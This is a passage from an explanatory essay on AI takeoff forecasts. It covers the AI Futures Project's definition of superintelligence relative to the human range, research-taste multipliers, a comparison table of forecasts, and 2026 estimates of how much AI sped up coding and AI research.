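The model's definition of superintelligence also depends on the human range. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Some professions are small and highly selective, so their actual median member would set an odd standard. AI Futures Project therefore defines the median professional as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained professionally for the task.

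The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher in the same way, using standard deviations. Suppose the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median one. The AI must be better than the best researcher by twice that gap, which puts it nine standard deviations above the median. On a normal curve, about one person in nine billion billion is that far above average. No such person has ever lived, so the definition has meaning only because the curve can be extended mathematically beyond real people.

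If AI moves up this scale at a constant speed, we can use the definition to calculate the takeoff time from the time AI takes to cross the human range. An AI that needs three years to get from the median professional to the best human will need another six to reach superintelligence. The width of the human range in points, brain volume or any other measure makes no difference, because that range is the unit for both distance and speed. Here, unusually, a claim about distance supports a claim about time, because someone has measured how long AI takes to cover part of the distance. If AI speeds up on the way, getting from the best human to superintelligence will take less than six years.

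Choosing a different multiple changes the forecast, even with the same evidence. If a superintelligence had to be only half a gap above the best human, instead of two gaps, the six years would fall to a year and a half. Nothing in the theory of minds makes two gaps the right threshold, but an explicit number is better than a vague phrase such as "far superhuman".

The width of the human range also matters because the model's forecast depends on how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median one. Lifland first estimated this ratio at 3.7. If every three standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, an AI nine standard deviations above the median learns about 51 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher does. With a ratio of 10, it would learn 1,000 times as much. A wide spread in research ability therefore makes a fast takeoff *more*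 likely in this model, because each step up the human range brings a bigger gain in research.

This reverses the usual association between a wide human range and slow progress. The reversal assumes that taste keeps multiplying at the same rate far beyond the best human. A survey with only twelve responses gives the forecasters a little evidence that the rate is steady between the median and the top, but no evidence about what happens at nine standard deviations. The model does include upper limits on taste.

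The table compares the forecasts.

| Forecast | Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | About 3 years |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI greatly surpasses them | Less than a year |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Human level | Superintelligence | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
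| AI Futures model, December 2025 | AI can do all of a leading company's coding | Twice the median-to-best gap above the best humans | 43% chance of less than 3 years |

Lifland raised the last figure to 60% after considering factors the model leaves out, mainly that AI may also automate chip design and production. In 2026 the group clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause by governments or companies would make the real times longer without showing that the model was wrong about r.

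### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The best-documented effect of AI on AI research by 2026 was on coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* collects several estimates of how much faster software engineers work with AI. A METR study found that they worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast as without it. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. The average estimate in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 was 4 times. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for all AI research labour, including coding.

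The survey answers are probably too high, because an earlier METR study found that people consistently overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The update argues that the trend is still informative. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of 1.25 times. A speed-up of 1 would mean no benefit from AI, so the benefit had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That growth figure is accurate if staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, but too high if they became more enthusiastic as the models became more famous.

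In a simple forecast based on these estimates, Kokotajlo assumes that engineers worked twice as fast with AI in mid-2026, that the benefit (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that AI can do all the coding when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The benefit must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 33 months starting from METR's upper figure of 1.2 times, or 13 months starting from the 4 times in Anthropic's survey. The large disagreement about the current speed-up therefore changes the date by less than two years, provided that the growth continues.

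A large speed-up in coding can have a small effect on research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 70% of the original time and research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would also have to help with choosing experiments, running them or understanding the results.

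This helps to explain why faster coding hadn't yet produced a dramatic change. Anthropic, which keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, found no sustained twofold acceleration in 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that research feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In the simple model, this could have two causes. If r is below 1, the feedback will never sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, however much of the research AI does. If r is above 1, the feedback is weak only because people still do too much of the work, and it could become self-sustaining once AI does nearly all of it. The overall speed-up in 2026 is consistent with either.

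A comparison with *AI 2027* is similarly mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them. AI's effect on research lagged well behind most other measures. Part of the reason is that the authors now think AI was helping less at the start of the scenario than they had assumed. Capabilities had thus stayed closer to the forecast than AI's effect on research, which was expected to speed up their growth.

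AI may be catching up with human experts in research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched the experts. These results led Lifland to raise his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how valuable taste is. But the tasks had checkable answers, unlike the open-ended questions on which Kirgis and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model had poor judgement.
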